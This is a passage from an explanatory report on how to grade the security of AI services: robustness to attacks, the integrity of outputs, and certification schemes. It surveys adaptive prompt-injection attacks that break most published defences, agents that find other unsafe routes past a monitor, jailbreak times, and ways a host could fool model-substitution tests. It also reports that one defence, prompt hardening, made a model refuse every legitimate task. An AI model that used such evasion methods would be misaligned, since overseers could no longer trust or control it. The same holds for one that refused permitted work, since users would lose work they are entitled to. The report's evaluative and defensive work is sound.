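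Beard, who works for the assurance firm LRQA, puts more weight on testing. He argues that governance documents don't prove that controls work, and he recommends using AISVS in penetration tests, where hired attackers try to break in. LRQA has a commercial interest in such tests too. But the difference matters to a buyer, because two vendors might both advertise "AISVS level 2" when one has only answered a questionnaire and the other has had a penetration test. On the illustrative scale, the questionnaire answers would support grade 1, while a penetration test by an outside team could support grade 3 if the attacks were adaptive.

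### AI-DAL: how much harm a failure could do

*AI-DAL* (Cox, 2024) borrows its levels from aviation. Since 1992, guidelines for aircraft software have sorted components into five design assurance levels, according to the worst effect a failure could have on the aircraft, its crew and its passengers. The levels range from E, where a failure would have no effect on safety, to A, where it could kill people or cause the loss of the aircraft. Evaluators examine the software more rigorously when the possible effect is worse.

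Cox, writing for the OWASP AI Exchange, adapts the three kinds of consequence to AI. The aircraft corresponds to the larger systems that depend on the AI system, the crew to the organisation that runs it, and the passengers to the people and society it affects. These include people who never chose to use the system, such as those whose loan applications an algorithm decides.

| Level | Connected systems | The organisation | People and society |
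|---|---|---|---|
| D | – | Costs of responding to an incident; theft or loss of a model or data | Inconvenience to users |
| C | Non-critical systems fail | The organisation fails | Economic, social or emotional harm |
| B | Mission-critical systems fail | The organisation fails, with significant effects on society | Significant economic, social or emotional harm |
| A | – | – | Physical harm, including death; civil unrest; legal or financial collapse |

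Level E remains for systems whose failure would affect none of the three, and Cox places it outside the scope of regulation.

The column for connected systems covers failures that spread. Cox's example is a company that uses faces or fingerprints to identify bank customers. If its service goes down, customers may be unable to use their accounts, and if there are enough of them, the wider economy could suffer. The column for the organisation covers large companies whose collapse would hurt others, even if their AI product seems harmless.

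Under AI-DAL, a hospital assistant that could leave out a penicillin allergy belongs at level A, since the patient could be injured or die. This is stricter than the aviation scheme AI-DAL is based on, where minor injuries to passengers belong at level C and level B already includes serious or fatal ones. Cox moves all physical harm to level A because she considers any degree of it unacceptable. As a result, level A would include many of a hospital's clinical systems, and a system that might cause a sprained wrist gets the same level as one that might bring down a country's financial system.

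By contrast, the theft of a model counts only at level D unless it leads to something worse. If a developer's model could help attackers, then to decide the level, the assessor would have to predict what a thief might do with the weights.

Cox deliberately ignores which attack might cause a failure and how likely the failure is, whereas the EU's Cybersecurity Act does consider likelihood. Leaving out probability makes an AI-DAL level easier to assign, since nobody has good figures for how often attackers will target a new kind of system. But like any severity rating, the level shows how much protection to demand of a product, not how much it has. An assistant with no safeguards gets the same level A as a well-defended one that could do the same harm.

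The evidence consists of a certification plan and a traceable record. The plan, modelled on the one aviation developers prepare, describes how the developer intends to comply. The record shows that the system meets the requirements of its level. Cox does not specify those requirements, and she leaves the plan's detailed contents and the method for producing the record to later work. A regulator could use her paper to sort systems by the harm they might do, but would still have to decide what a level A developer must build and test.

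She relies on documents for practical reasons. Testing every AI system for robustness could cost regulators too much, and detailed technical rules could be out of date almost as soon as they appeared. She also cites estimates that safety-critical software can cost 20 to 30 times as much as ordinary software, so imposing such standards on everyone could encourage companies to game the system. These are good reasons to start with consequences and save expensive scrutiny for the systems that could do the most harm, but weaker reasons to skip tests at level A, where a false record could lead to deaths.

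AI-DAL and AISVS could complement each other as targets and capabilities do in IEC 62443. A hospital, for example, could use AI-DAL to set its target and AISVS requirements to check whether a product meets it. Cox's paper came out before AISVS 1.0 and does not link the two, so someone would first have to decide which requirements apply at each AI-DAL level.

### Baselines without levels

Several influential texts set a single standard for everyone. OWASP's Top 10 lists are the simplest of these, since they aim only to make developers aware of common risks. The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) announced a new edition of its list for language-model applications in September, along with an Agent Control Standard for securing AI agents.

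ETSI, a European standards body, published EN 304 223 in January 2026. It sets out 13 principles for securing AI systems, including protecting models and data, testing, and monitoring a system's behaviour. A baseline like this helps a buyer rule out careless vendors, but it isn't much use for choosing between two that comply, even if one hired adaptive attackers to test its system for a month and the other ran a short list of known prompts.

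The EU's AI Act is law, and its Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". The article has no scale of levels, and what is appropriate depends on the system's purpose and the state of the art. Unlike a four-property class, the Act uses "robustness" mainly for resilience to errors and faults, and covers crafted inputs, poisoned training data and attacks on confidentiality under cybersecurity. A vendor's claim to be "robust under Article 15" would therefore not mean that the service resists jailbreaks.

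Engineers have to translate the article into specific protections. Standard Intelligence's *AI Specific Threats* matches the duty to OWASP's Top 10 and MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, and then to controls and paperwork. Other firms could reasonably draw up a different list. In July 2026, amendments to the Act postponed the duties for high-risk systems, some to 2 December 2027 and others to 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported that month.

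### Audits and commercial certificates

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, publishes a catalogue of AI security controls with instructions for auditors. The June 2026 version requires an independent assessment at least once a year. Under the Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)*, the auditor collects the provider's existing security reports and checks whether they cover AI-specific risks. A hospital could usefully ask its vendor the same question, because the vendor's existing certificate may cover its servers and staff passwords but not poisoned letters.

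The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)*, which cover companies that supply the model itself, direct auditors to examine controls on data handling, model access and update integrity. Auditors also look for assessments of robustness and adversarial threats, and confirm that red teaming (testing by simulated attack) follows a formal, documented process. This adds independent review, which AISVS leaves open. However, an auditor can confirm that a process exists without running any attacks, in which case the strength of the evidence depends on the testers the provider chose.

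A yearly audit can also become outdated before the next one. For example, an audit of Anthropic's Fable 5 in July 2026 would have examined a model that had a successor by September. The guidelines partly address this by having auditors check that past audit results and model changes are traceable.

HITRUST, whose security certificates are common in American healthcare, has drafted requirements for AI systems. One requirement, on configuration management, covers the datasets, the model, the servers that run it and its settings. This matters for output integrity because nobody can trace a summary to a declared configuration unless the provider has recorded which parts belonged to it. Other draft requirements cover encoding model outputs safely and limiting their precision, since very precise outputs can help an attacker copy a model or learn about its training data.

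The assessor's instructions for the configuration requirement include confirming that a policy exists, whether written or undocumented, and scoring it against a rubric. A good policy makes careful work more likely, but it supports only grade 1 on the illustrative scale because it records what the provider intends to do.

### What each scheme measures

The table shows what each scheme measures and which properties it addresses. "Partly" means that a scheme has requirements related to a property but does not cover all of it.

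| Scheme | What it measures | Adversarial robustness | Output integrity | Confidentiality | Auditability | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISVS 1.0 | Levels 1 to 3: security features and depth of testing together | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Anyone, including the developer |
| AI-DAL | Levels E to A: the harm a failure could do | No | No | No | No | A regulator, from the developer's documents |
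| ETSI EN 304 223 | No level: 13 principles | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Depends on who applies it |
| AI Act, Article 15 | No scale: an "appropriate" level | Yes, under cybersecurity | Partly | Partly | No; other articles cover records | Depends on the type of system |
| Cloud Security Alliance guidelines | Whether controls exist and work as described | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | An independent auditor, at least yearly |
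| HITRUST draft requirements | Policies and controls, scored against a rubric | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | An assessor |

None of these schemes, as their documents describe them, gives a service a single class based on all four properties and backed by independent testing. AISVS has graded levels and covers much of the subject matter, but developers can verify their own systems. The Cloud Security Alliance requires independent auditors, who may rely on attack tests run by others. A closer match may exist outside the table, since other certificates are available, including AIUC-1 for AI agents, and China grades information systems under national rules.

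Some scales grade a single property in more detail. Researchers have proposed levels for robustness alone, RAND has defined security levels for protecting model weights, and Brundage and colleagues have defined assurance levels for how thoroughly auditors examine a company.

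## How can resistance to attack be graded?

The most common measure of adversarial robustness is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in a test that achieve their goal. A rate of zero is stronger evidence of robustness when the testers tried many different attacks and changed their methods after the first attempts failed.

### What a rate of zero can support

Yin (2026), in *The Same Zero*, attacked a small test agent 360 times. The agent was a language model with tools for jobs such as transferring money, sending email and deleting files. With one of Yin's defences in place, none of the 360 attacks succeeded.

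The true success rate could still be above zero. To see how far above, find the rate p at which 360 failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^360 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/360) ≈ 0.0083

The result, 0.83% per attempt, is the 95% upper bound. A handy approximation is 3 divided by the number of failed attempts.

Even a 0.83% success rate can be dangerous, because attackers can keep trying. Over 100 independent attempts at that rate, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − 0.0083)^100, or about 56%. The test therefore can't rule out that, if a hospital assistant with this defence received 100 poisoned letters, at least one would more likely than not succeed. To rule out a chance above 5% with the same confidence, testers would need about 5,800 failed attacks in a row.

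These figures assume the attempts are independent. Yin's 360 attacks covered 30 scenarios, each in 12 variants. An agent that refuses to pay a stranger in one variant will probably refuse in others too. If all 12 variants of a scenario succeed or fail together, the test has only 30 independent results, and the upper bound rises to 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or about 9.5%.

In Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1, some scenarios were much easier to attack than others. The weaker attacker made 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios and succeeded in 2.05% of all attempts. If every attempt had had the same independent chance of success, the attacker would have succeeded at least once in about 39 scenarios, but it did so in only 18. When results cluster this strongly, a buyer learns more from new scenarios than from further attempts at the old ones.

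The result also depends on what counts as a success. Yin counted an attack on the test agent only if it had a real effect, such as a completed transfer or a deleted file. Counting every harmful action the agent proposed would have given a much higher success rate. Automatic scoring can be wrong too. When Yin repeated the experiment on AgentDojo, a public set of test tasks for agents, the official checks missed 11 attacks that an independent reviewer confirmed.

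### Why fixed attack sets mislead

A static test replays the same attack texts against every product. It is inexpensive and repeatable, but a low attack success rate may have nothing to do with the defence. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates new injections, the static attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.3% of the time when the model had no added defence. A vendor could have added a useless filter to that model and still reported a rate near zero.

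The choice of attacks can also change the result. Yin tried four families of attack equally often on an undefended agent doing AgentDojo's banking tasks. The overall success rate was 4.3%, but one family succeeded 13.2% of the time and another never did. *PIArena* (2026) compared defences across several benchmarks and found that defences effective on one often fail on others.

Static tests also miss how attackers adapt to a defence. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares the most successful static attack on each of several defences with the most successful adaptive one. On the small model Qwen3-4B, the average success rate rose from 21.7% with static attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the rise was smaller, at 11.5 percentage points. Adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against some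 defences that had low static rates.

### What adaptive attackers can do

The best-known study of adaptive attacks, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks raised the rate above 90% for most of the defences.

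An adaptive attack is a loop. The attacker proposes some inputs, scores the service's responses, keeps the most promising inputs and revises them. Nasr and colleagues ran this loop with three kinds of software and with more than 500 people in an online contest. They covered four types of defence:

- **Extra instructions to the model.** Static attacks on two such defences succeeded as rarely as 1% of the time, while an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time.
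- **Training on known attacks.** For one model trained this way, the rate rose from 2% to 96%.
- **Separate detectors that screen inputs or outputs.** Adaptive attacks beat three of the four more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time.
- **Checks that rely on a secret.** One defence runs the model a second time with a hidden dummy task and compares the results. Attacks succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of the design and 95% of the time with it.

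The human contestants and the automated search both attacked a subset of the scenarios. The contestants together broke all of them, while the search broke 69%. Software-only tests can therefore miss weaknesses that people would find.

These figures show that the defences can be broken, but not what resources an attacker would need. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power and picked the attack they expected to work best on each defence. They also warn against comparing the rates across defences, because the test tasks differed. A detector that a determined expert can beat may still stop an amateur who copies an attack from a website, and Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors are useful for this.

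Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) varied the attacker's strength in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*. They used 16 AI agents that shared notes and could together make up to 320 attempts per scenario to get the target model to use a tool unrelated to the user's request. In the main comparison, where weaker Gemini models ran the attack, Google's Gemini 4 Argon withstood the first 150 attempts in all 100 scenarios. When Argon itself ran the attack, the attack succeeded in 13 scenarios within 150 attempts and in 34 within 320.

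The confidence bound applies only to the attacker used in the test. No breaches in 100 independent scenarios gives a 95% upper bound of about 3%, yet a stronger attacker with the same number of attempts succeeded in 13%. The results also apply only to the model, because Kurakin and colleagues switched off the outer safeguards that Google places around it.

Attackers can also learn from one scenario to the next. The smaller Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood 150 attempts by Argon in 35% of scenarios when the attackers started without stored strategies. That figure fell to 5% when they could save and reuse what worked. A test that makes attackers start afresh each time may underestimate a real attacker who has practised on other hospitals.

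An adaptive attack can fail because it is a poor attack. *RAISED* (2026), which trains models to resist injections, also tested an automated adaptive attacker. The attacker got no feedback it could use to improve, so the paper does not count its failure as evidence of robustness. A grader should require testers to show that their method succeeds against some target, such as the same service with its defences switched off.

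*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine configurations against an attacker that adapted over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. But a filter in ordinary application code, which checked replies before the user saw them, let through none of the planted secrets in 15,000 attacks.

### *The Same Zero*: where the protection comes from

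Yin argues that two defences with the same attack success rate can offer different guarantees. Yin classifies defences into six levels by what they rely on to decide whether to allow an action.

| Level | Basis for the decision | What it can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | The language model's own judgement | Nothing |
| L1 | Fixed rules, such as a list of forbidden words | Correct application of the rule, which an attacker may evade by rewording |
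| L2 | Objective facts, such as events that the platform records | Correct decisions about what it checks, but nothing about what it overlooks |
| L3 | A system whose behaviour can be fully determined, such as a sandbox | One property, throughout a stated scope |
| L4 | The same kind of system, with wider coverage | All the specified properties of one domain |
| L5 | None | Complete protection everywhere, which Yin considers impossible |

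Yin sorted 22 defences into these levels and built four simple defences to test. Prompt hardening tells the model to ignore instructions in outside content and to take no high-risk action unless the user explicitly asks. A keyword filter looks for words such as "transfer" and "delete". A confirmation gate blocks high-risk actions unless the platform has its own record that the user confirmed them. A parameter sandbox checks the details of each action, such as the recipient of a payment, against permitted values.

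The main test used the language model DeepSeek-chat, with 30 malicious scenarios and 20 legitimate tasks. The adaptive attacker learned why each attempt had failed and rewrote it.

| Defence | Level | Static attacks | Adaptive, 3 rounds | Adaptive, 7 rounds | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 33.3% | – | – | 20 of 20 |
| Prompt hardening | L0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 of 20 |
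| Keyword filter | L1 | 20.0% | 46.7% | 83.3% | 20 of 20 |
| Confirmation gate | L1/L2 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20 of 20 |
| Parameter sandbox | L3 | 6.7% | 20.0% | 30.0% | 20 of 20 |

No attack succeeded against either prompt hardening or the confirmation gate, even when the attacker knew the model's instructions. But prompt hardening also stopped all the legitimate work. Under static attack, the hardened model still proposed the harmful action 22% of the time, mostly without the details needed to carry it out. Prompt hardening's result therefore depended on how this particular model responded to the instructions.

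With the gate in place, the model proposed the harmful action in about half of the static attacks and in 83% of cases after seven adaptive rounds. The gate blocked the action every time because the attacker could not write to the platform's record of confirmations. A hospital could do the same by requiring a doctor to approve each outgoing record in a part of the software that the model can't operate.

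The levels don't rank defences by how many attacks they stop. The L3 sandbox let through more attacks than the L1/L2 gate, because an action can have permitted details and still be harmful. The L0 defence withstood every attack in this test, though Yin expects it to fail against a strong enough attacker. The case against it rests on reasoning about how it works and on results from elsewhere.

Those results come mainly from AgentDojo's banking tasks, where Yin compared two pairs of defences in 576 trials each. Attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time against the gate and sandbox, 1.9% against prompt hardening and the keyword filter, and 4.3% against an undefended agent. The difference between the two pairs was not quite statistically significant at the usual 5% level (two-sided p = 0.056).

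The defences also affected legitimate work differently in this test. The agent with the gate and sandbox completed 79.7% of its legitimate tasks, compared with 87.7% with the other pair of defences and 86.6% with none. Prompt hardening did no visible harm here, although it had stopped all useful work in the first test, so that earlier result may be largely due to the testbed. AgentDojo's own tool filter stopped every attack but cut task completion to 25%.

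All three attacks that beat the gate and sandbox changed a password. The gate missed them because it checked recipients, and a password change doesn't have one. Better code alone won't solve the problem in another task, where the user asks the agent to pay a new landlord whose account number is the one the attacker uses in other tasks. If the list of permitted accounts includes that number, the attacks get through, and if it doesn't, the rent goes unpaid. In AgentDojo's travel, workspace and Slack tasks, where legitimate contacts change more often, the gate and sandbox did not significantly improve on an undefended agent.

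The study is small, and one person devised the levels, built the defences and the first testbed, and ran the comparison. Even with 20 out of 20 legitimate tasks completed, the failure rate could be as high as 14%. Language models assigned the levels in the reliability check. Two of them agreed on 20 of the 22 defences, but they came from the same model family and could share the same mistakes. The exact percentages therefore deserve little weight. The claim that an attacker can't forge a confirmation is easier to verify, because an independent engineer can inspect how a product stores its confirmations.

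*Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a broader review by Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), cites an experiment in which a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Nobody has replicated the experiment, but it is a good reason to publish the share of legitimate tasks completed alongside any robustness grade.

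### Measuring the attacker's effort

Resistance can also be graded by how long skilled attackers need to get past the defences. This resembles attack potential in the Common Criteria, but uses observed working time rather than a table of points.

The most prominent figures come from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) describes a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reports that the time needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours. A summary of a talk by the head of the Institute's red team (Davies, 2025, *State of Jailbreaks*) puts the change at 10 minutes to 7 hours. The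 Institute has found weaknesses in every system it has tested.

The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) described how the lab's team got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours.

The hours an attack takes are easier for a buyer to interpret than its success rate. A hospital can ask whether anyone who wants its records would spend a working day on the attack. But the time depends on what the attacker wants. Davies describes a model that took about 5 hours to jailbreak for help with biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. The 5-hour figure would badly mislead a hospital, whose main worry is that the assistant might leak records or falsify a summary. A more capable model isn't necessarily safer either, since the talk's summary reports only a weak correlation between capability and resistance to jailbreaks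 (R² = 0.097).

Each time to a first jailbreak is also a single measurement, and a team that is luckier or knows the product better might need less time. If a team finds nothing in 80 hours, the result is "more than 80 hours for this team". New tools can shorten the time too. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Grades based on expert hours should include the date and the tools the experts used, because a later attacker may be able to automate most of the work.

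### Robustness with a mathematical guarantee

For some image classifiers, testers can prove that small enough changes to an input will not alter the answer. The best-known method is randomized smoothing, for which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved a tight guarantee in 2019.

The system makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. If the majority is large, a slight change to the original image can't move enough votes to overturn it. The guarantee covers every change up to a distance R:

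R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)]

Here σ is the strength of the noise, pA is a lower bound on the probability of the most common answer, and pB is an upper bound on the probability of the runner-up. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. Setting pB to 1 − pA simplifies the formula to R = σ × Φ⁻¹(pA).

Suppose a hospital's classifier checks X-rays for fractures. Each pixel has a value from 0 (black) to 1 (white), the noise has σ = 0.5, and the classifier answers "fracture" for all 360 noisy copies of one image. The calculation used for Yin's 360 attacks gives pA = 1 − 0.0083 = 0.9917, with 95% confidence. The assumption of independence holds here because the tester draws fresh noise for each copy. Since Φ⁻¹(0.9917) is about 2.40, R is 0.5 × 2.40 = 1.20.

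Distance here means the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Turning one black pixel white gives a distance of 1, so it can't change the answer, but turning two white gives 1.41, which is outside the guarantee. Within the radius, the guarantee holds against any attacker, including one who knows everything about the classifier. It doesn't cover someone who pastes a visible label onto the X-ray, and it doesn't show that "fracture" was the right diagnosis.

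The method doesn't work for a hospital assistant that reads and writes free text, because no simple measure of distance between texts separates harmless edits from dangerous ones. Changing "5 mg" to "50 mg" adds one character but makes the dose ten times larger, while an entire paragraph can be reworded without changing its meaning. An attacker who writes the whole letter also doesn't have to stay close to an original. Smoothing also needs a vote among a fixed set of answers, but two good summaries of the same letter may use different words throughout. Researchers have adapted smoothing to text classifiers, where it can cover a limited number of changed words, but this is far less than securing an open-ended conversation would require.

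Other formal methods have not filled the gap. Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies on specifying, checking and enforcing safe behaviour in language-model agents, and found no system that gives formally grounded guarantees for a whole task. One obstacle is stating the requirement precisely. On one benchmark, language models correctly translated only 24.8% to 34.2% of plain-language descriptions into a formal planning language. Guarantees are more realistic for narrow properties, such as which part of the software can send a message.

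### Levels for robustness alone

Chen and Das (2023), in *AI Maintenance*, propose six levels of AI robustness, modelled on the levels of automation for self-driving cars.

| Level | What the model withstands |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing beyond what standard training provides |
| 1 | Natural changes in the data, such as traffic signs under different skies |
| 2 | The worst case of a single risk, such as maliciously altered inputs |
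| 3 | Several selected risks |
| 4 | All known risks |
| 5 | All known risks, with protection that follows human values and feedback and adds new defences automatically |

These levels measure how many kinds of risk a model withstands, whereas Yin's levels concern the source of a protection and the illustrative scale concerns the evidence for it. Chen and Das make a similar distinction about testing, since they think a fixed dataset is probably enough to assess level 1, while level 2 and above require an active search for failures.

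The levels don't specify how strong the attacker is. A model could qualify for level 2 whether it withstands altered inputs for an hour or a month. The requirements for level 4 also change over time, because each newly discovered type of attack joins the known risks, so an unchanged model could drop from level 4 to level 3.

*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent proposal for how auditors should reach their conclusions. It draws 43 requirements from 74 papers, and 128 practitioners rated them. About 81% of the ratings expressed agreement or strong agreement. The practitioners' comments led to a 44th requirement, on outside components and suppliers, which matters to a hospital whose vendor rents its language model from another company. The ratings show that practitioners consider the list sensible, but nobody has yet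 tested whether it improves real audits.

Owotogbe and colleagues also require a robustness claim to state the system under assessment, the behaviour it must maintain, the conditions, and the criterion for passing. A usable claim would be "Version 3.2 of the assistant, with its standard filters, sends no patient record outside the hospital in any of 300 separate scenarios when an outside team that knows the filters makes up to 200 attempts at each."

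This wording also helps with dependent attempts. The 200 attempts become part of the attacker's budget, and each scenario counts once, as either broken or intact. If the scenarios are different enough from one another and all 300 stay intact, we can be 95% confident that an attacker of that strength would break no more than about 1% of similar scenarios.

### Applying the illustrative grades

On the illustrative scale, a vendor's description of its defences supports grade 1, tests by the vendor support grade 2, and adaptive attacks by outsiders support grade 3. For grade 4, an outside engineer could confirm that every route for sending patient records requires approval that the model can't give. An outside reviewer could also verify the smoothing calculation for an X-ray classifier, though that grade would cover only changes to the image within the stated radius.

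Yin's confirmation gate would stay at grade 2 on the published evidence, because its designer also tested it. It could reach grade 4 if an outside reviewer confirmed that nobody can forge the approvals and that the gate covers every relevant action. The reviewer would need to look for gaps like the password change, which more tests on payments would not have revealed.

For grades 2 and 3, the provider should publish the attacker's budget, the number of separate scenarios and the share of legitimate tasks the service completed. All of this applies only if the tested model is the one in service, which is a question of output integrity.

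Many of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke could still receive grade 2 for a claim to block a particular list of published attacks, but no grade for a general claim to resist prompt injection.

Providers could also inflate a grade by choosing an easy claim. Suppose the hospital assistant has grade 4 evidence that letters can't make it send records to outsiders, but only grade 2 evidence that they can't make it omit an allergy from a summary. Publishing only a robustness grade of 4 would hide the weaker result from the doctors who rely on the summaries. A scheme could prevent this by fixing the list of claims for each type of service and taking the lowest grade among them, here 2.

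## How can the integrity of outputs be graded?

A doctor reading a summary can't tell which model wrote it or whether anyone changed it before it reached the ward. So a grade for output integrity has to be based on checks along the route from the stored weights to the screen, and each check covers only part of that route.

### Where an answer can change

Suppose the hospital assistant runs on an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights, and a separate hosting company loads those weights onto its servers. The assistant adds its standing instructions to a patient's letter, the model writes the summary one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the server sends the text to the ward.

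| Point on the route | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Stored weights | An intruder edits the file |
| Loading | The host loads a cheaper model or a compressed copy |
| Instructions and settings | The host adds instructions of its own or changes how the model picks its words |
| Running server | An intruder, or the host, alters the software that generates or filters the text |
| Delivery | A reseller, or someone on the network, edits the finished summary |

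The most obvious motive for swapping models is to save money. Quantisation compresses a model by storing each weight less precisely, so a 4-bit copy needs about a quarter of the memory of a 16-bit one. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) add in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that a busy host might divert requests to a less loaded model without meaning any harm. A poisoned letter isn't in the table because it counts against robustness.

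### Signed model files

The check that takes the least effort detects changes to the stored weights. The developer computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one weight does, and signs it with a private key. The host computes the hash of its own copy and uses the developer's public key to check it against the signature. A mismatch reveals a damaged download or an edited file.

A valid signature shows who released a file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the file is safe. Grzelak, Olive and Pande, in *Security Assurance in the Age of Generative AI*, warn that some model formats can carry code that runs as the model loads, and that a developer could sign such a file without noticing the code. They mention Safetensors, a format that stores only weights and descriptive data, as a remedy.

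The signature also doesn't show which model the service is running. A host can verify the right file and then load another. If the host compresses the model, the new file no longer matches the developer's signature, so someone has to sign the compressed copy and declare it. The hospital cannot see from outside whether the host has swapped or compressed the model.

### Comparing a service with a reference model

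An outsider can test the running service by comparing its answers with those of a trusted copy. Language models usually choose words partly at random, so the same model gives different answers to the same prompt. The tester therefore has to collect many answers from each and test whether both sets could have come from the same model.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, used 25 prompts with about 10 answers each, cut off at 50 tokens. Their measure counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. Suppose two reference answers agree at 20 positions on average, two answers from the service agree at 24, and one answer from each source agrees with the other at 18. The distance between the sources is then:

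20 + 24 − 2 × 18 = 8

If both sources were the same model, all three averages would be about equal and the distance would be close to zero. The tester checks whether a distance of 8 is too large to be due to chance by repeating the calculation many times with both sets drawn from the reference model.

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints (the addresses at which companies serve models) for four of Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights, and no audit cost more than a dollar. Some deviated as much as if the host had used a different model. Compression, a watermark or a wrongly implemented setting can have the same effect, so this doesn't prove that the host swapped models. Liang, a coauthor, co-founded Together AI, one of the hosts that passed every test, and the paper discloses this.

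A cheating host can avoid detection in several ways. When Cai and colleagues mixed answers from a compressed copy of a model into those of the original, the test did no better than chance once a fifth of the answers came from the copy. A host can also recognise well-known test prompts and send only those to the genuine model. Asking the model its name doesn't help, because the host can instruct it to give a different one. In earlier work, classifiers trained on writing style could tell different models apart about 98% of the time, but in Cai's tests they scored around 50% on compressed copies, the same as guessing.

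The risk is greater with resellers that don't document where their answers come from. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, tested the model identity of 24 endpoints from three such resellers, and 11 failed. On medical exam questions, Google's Gemini-2.5-flash answered 83.82% correctly through the official service and about 37% through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues caution that their test can't prove which model was running, and that the three resellers may not represent the market.

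### The newest substitution tests

Honest hosts also change a model's answers, for instance by adjusting its temperature (how much randomness it allows) or adding a default instruction. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tries to distinguish these changes from the substitution of another model. It assumes that an honest setting shifts all the answers a little, while occasional substitution produces a few answers that the claimed model would have been very unlikely to write.

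The tester runs the claimed model on its own computer and scores every token by its surprise, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. Each answer then gets a score:

z = (total surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

If the tokens in a summary have a total surprise of 62, and the model's own text would average 44 with a standard deviation of 5, then the summary's z-score is 3.6. The method first finds the temperature at which the scores center on zero, which accounts for most of the honest variation. It then counts the answers with z-scores above 3. For short answers from the model Qwen3.8-27B, the threshold was 7 out of 200, so an eighth outlier would trigger an alarm.

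Across 26 honest endpoints with ordinary settings, the test's false-alarm rate was at most 6.9%. The next table gives the chance that 200 test requests, costing under $0.16 in total, will detect a host that diverts 10% of its requests.

| Claimed model | Substitute | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another family | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 83% | 99% |
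| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an outside host | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B from its developer's own platform | 42% | 0% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Gemma-4-26B-A4B, a cheaper relative | 89% | 100% |

The previous release is the hardest to detect, and a careless host could plausibly leave it running. Audits often missed compressed models too, raising an alarm at most 0.3% of the time for three hosts that serve Qwen in a 4-bit format. But one host that openly adds its own instructions set off the alarm in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. The hospital would have to ask that host what it had changed before accusing it of swapping the model.

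The company TokenRhythm Technologies developed API-TAIL and ran these tests itself. It simulated the dishonest hosts by mixing answers from two models, so a host that actively tries to fool the method might evade detection more often. In the same comparison, an adapted version of Gao's test detected none of the 10% substitutions, although Gao and colleagues designed the original for simpler conditions.

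Compression may be easier to detect with the right questions. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) found that success depends on both the prompt and the model, and gives a formula for the number of requests a tester needs:

m = ln(1/δ) / (ε × q)

Here δ is the acceptable chance of missing the substitution, ε is the share of requests the host diverts, and q is the share of diverted answers that are recognisable. If the host diverts 1% of requests and half of those answers are recognisable, a tester who accepts a 5% chance of missing the substitution needs about 600 requests. Repeating the test also raises the chance of a false alarm. If each test has a 5% false-alarm rate and the results are independent, a hospital that tests an honest host every month has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

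API-TAIL needs the weights of the claimed model, so outsiders can't use it to test a closed model such as Fable 5.1. They can still compare a reseller with Anthropic's own service, or this month's answers with last month's, as Gao and colleagues suggest. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) makes this cheaper by identifying models from one-token answers, such as the number each model tends to give when asked for a random one. None of these comparisons would reveal that Anthropic itself had been serving the wrong model from the start. Fable 5.1 also hands some requests to Opus 4.8, so a tester would have to avoid mistaking this declared fallback for fraud.

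### Attestation

Statistical tests assess a batch of answers. Attestation can instead tie each connection to a particular model, if the host runs it in a trusted execution environment, a hardware-isolated area that the machine's operator should be unable to read or change. The hospital's software would check it as follows:

1. When the protected area starts, the hardware hashes the software it loads. This hash is the measurement.
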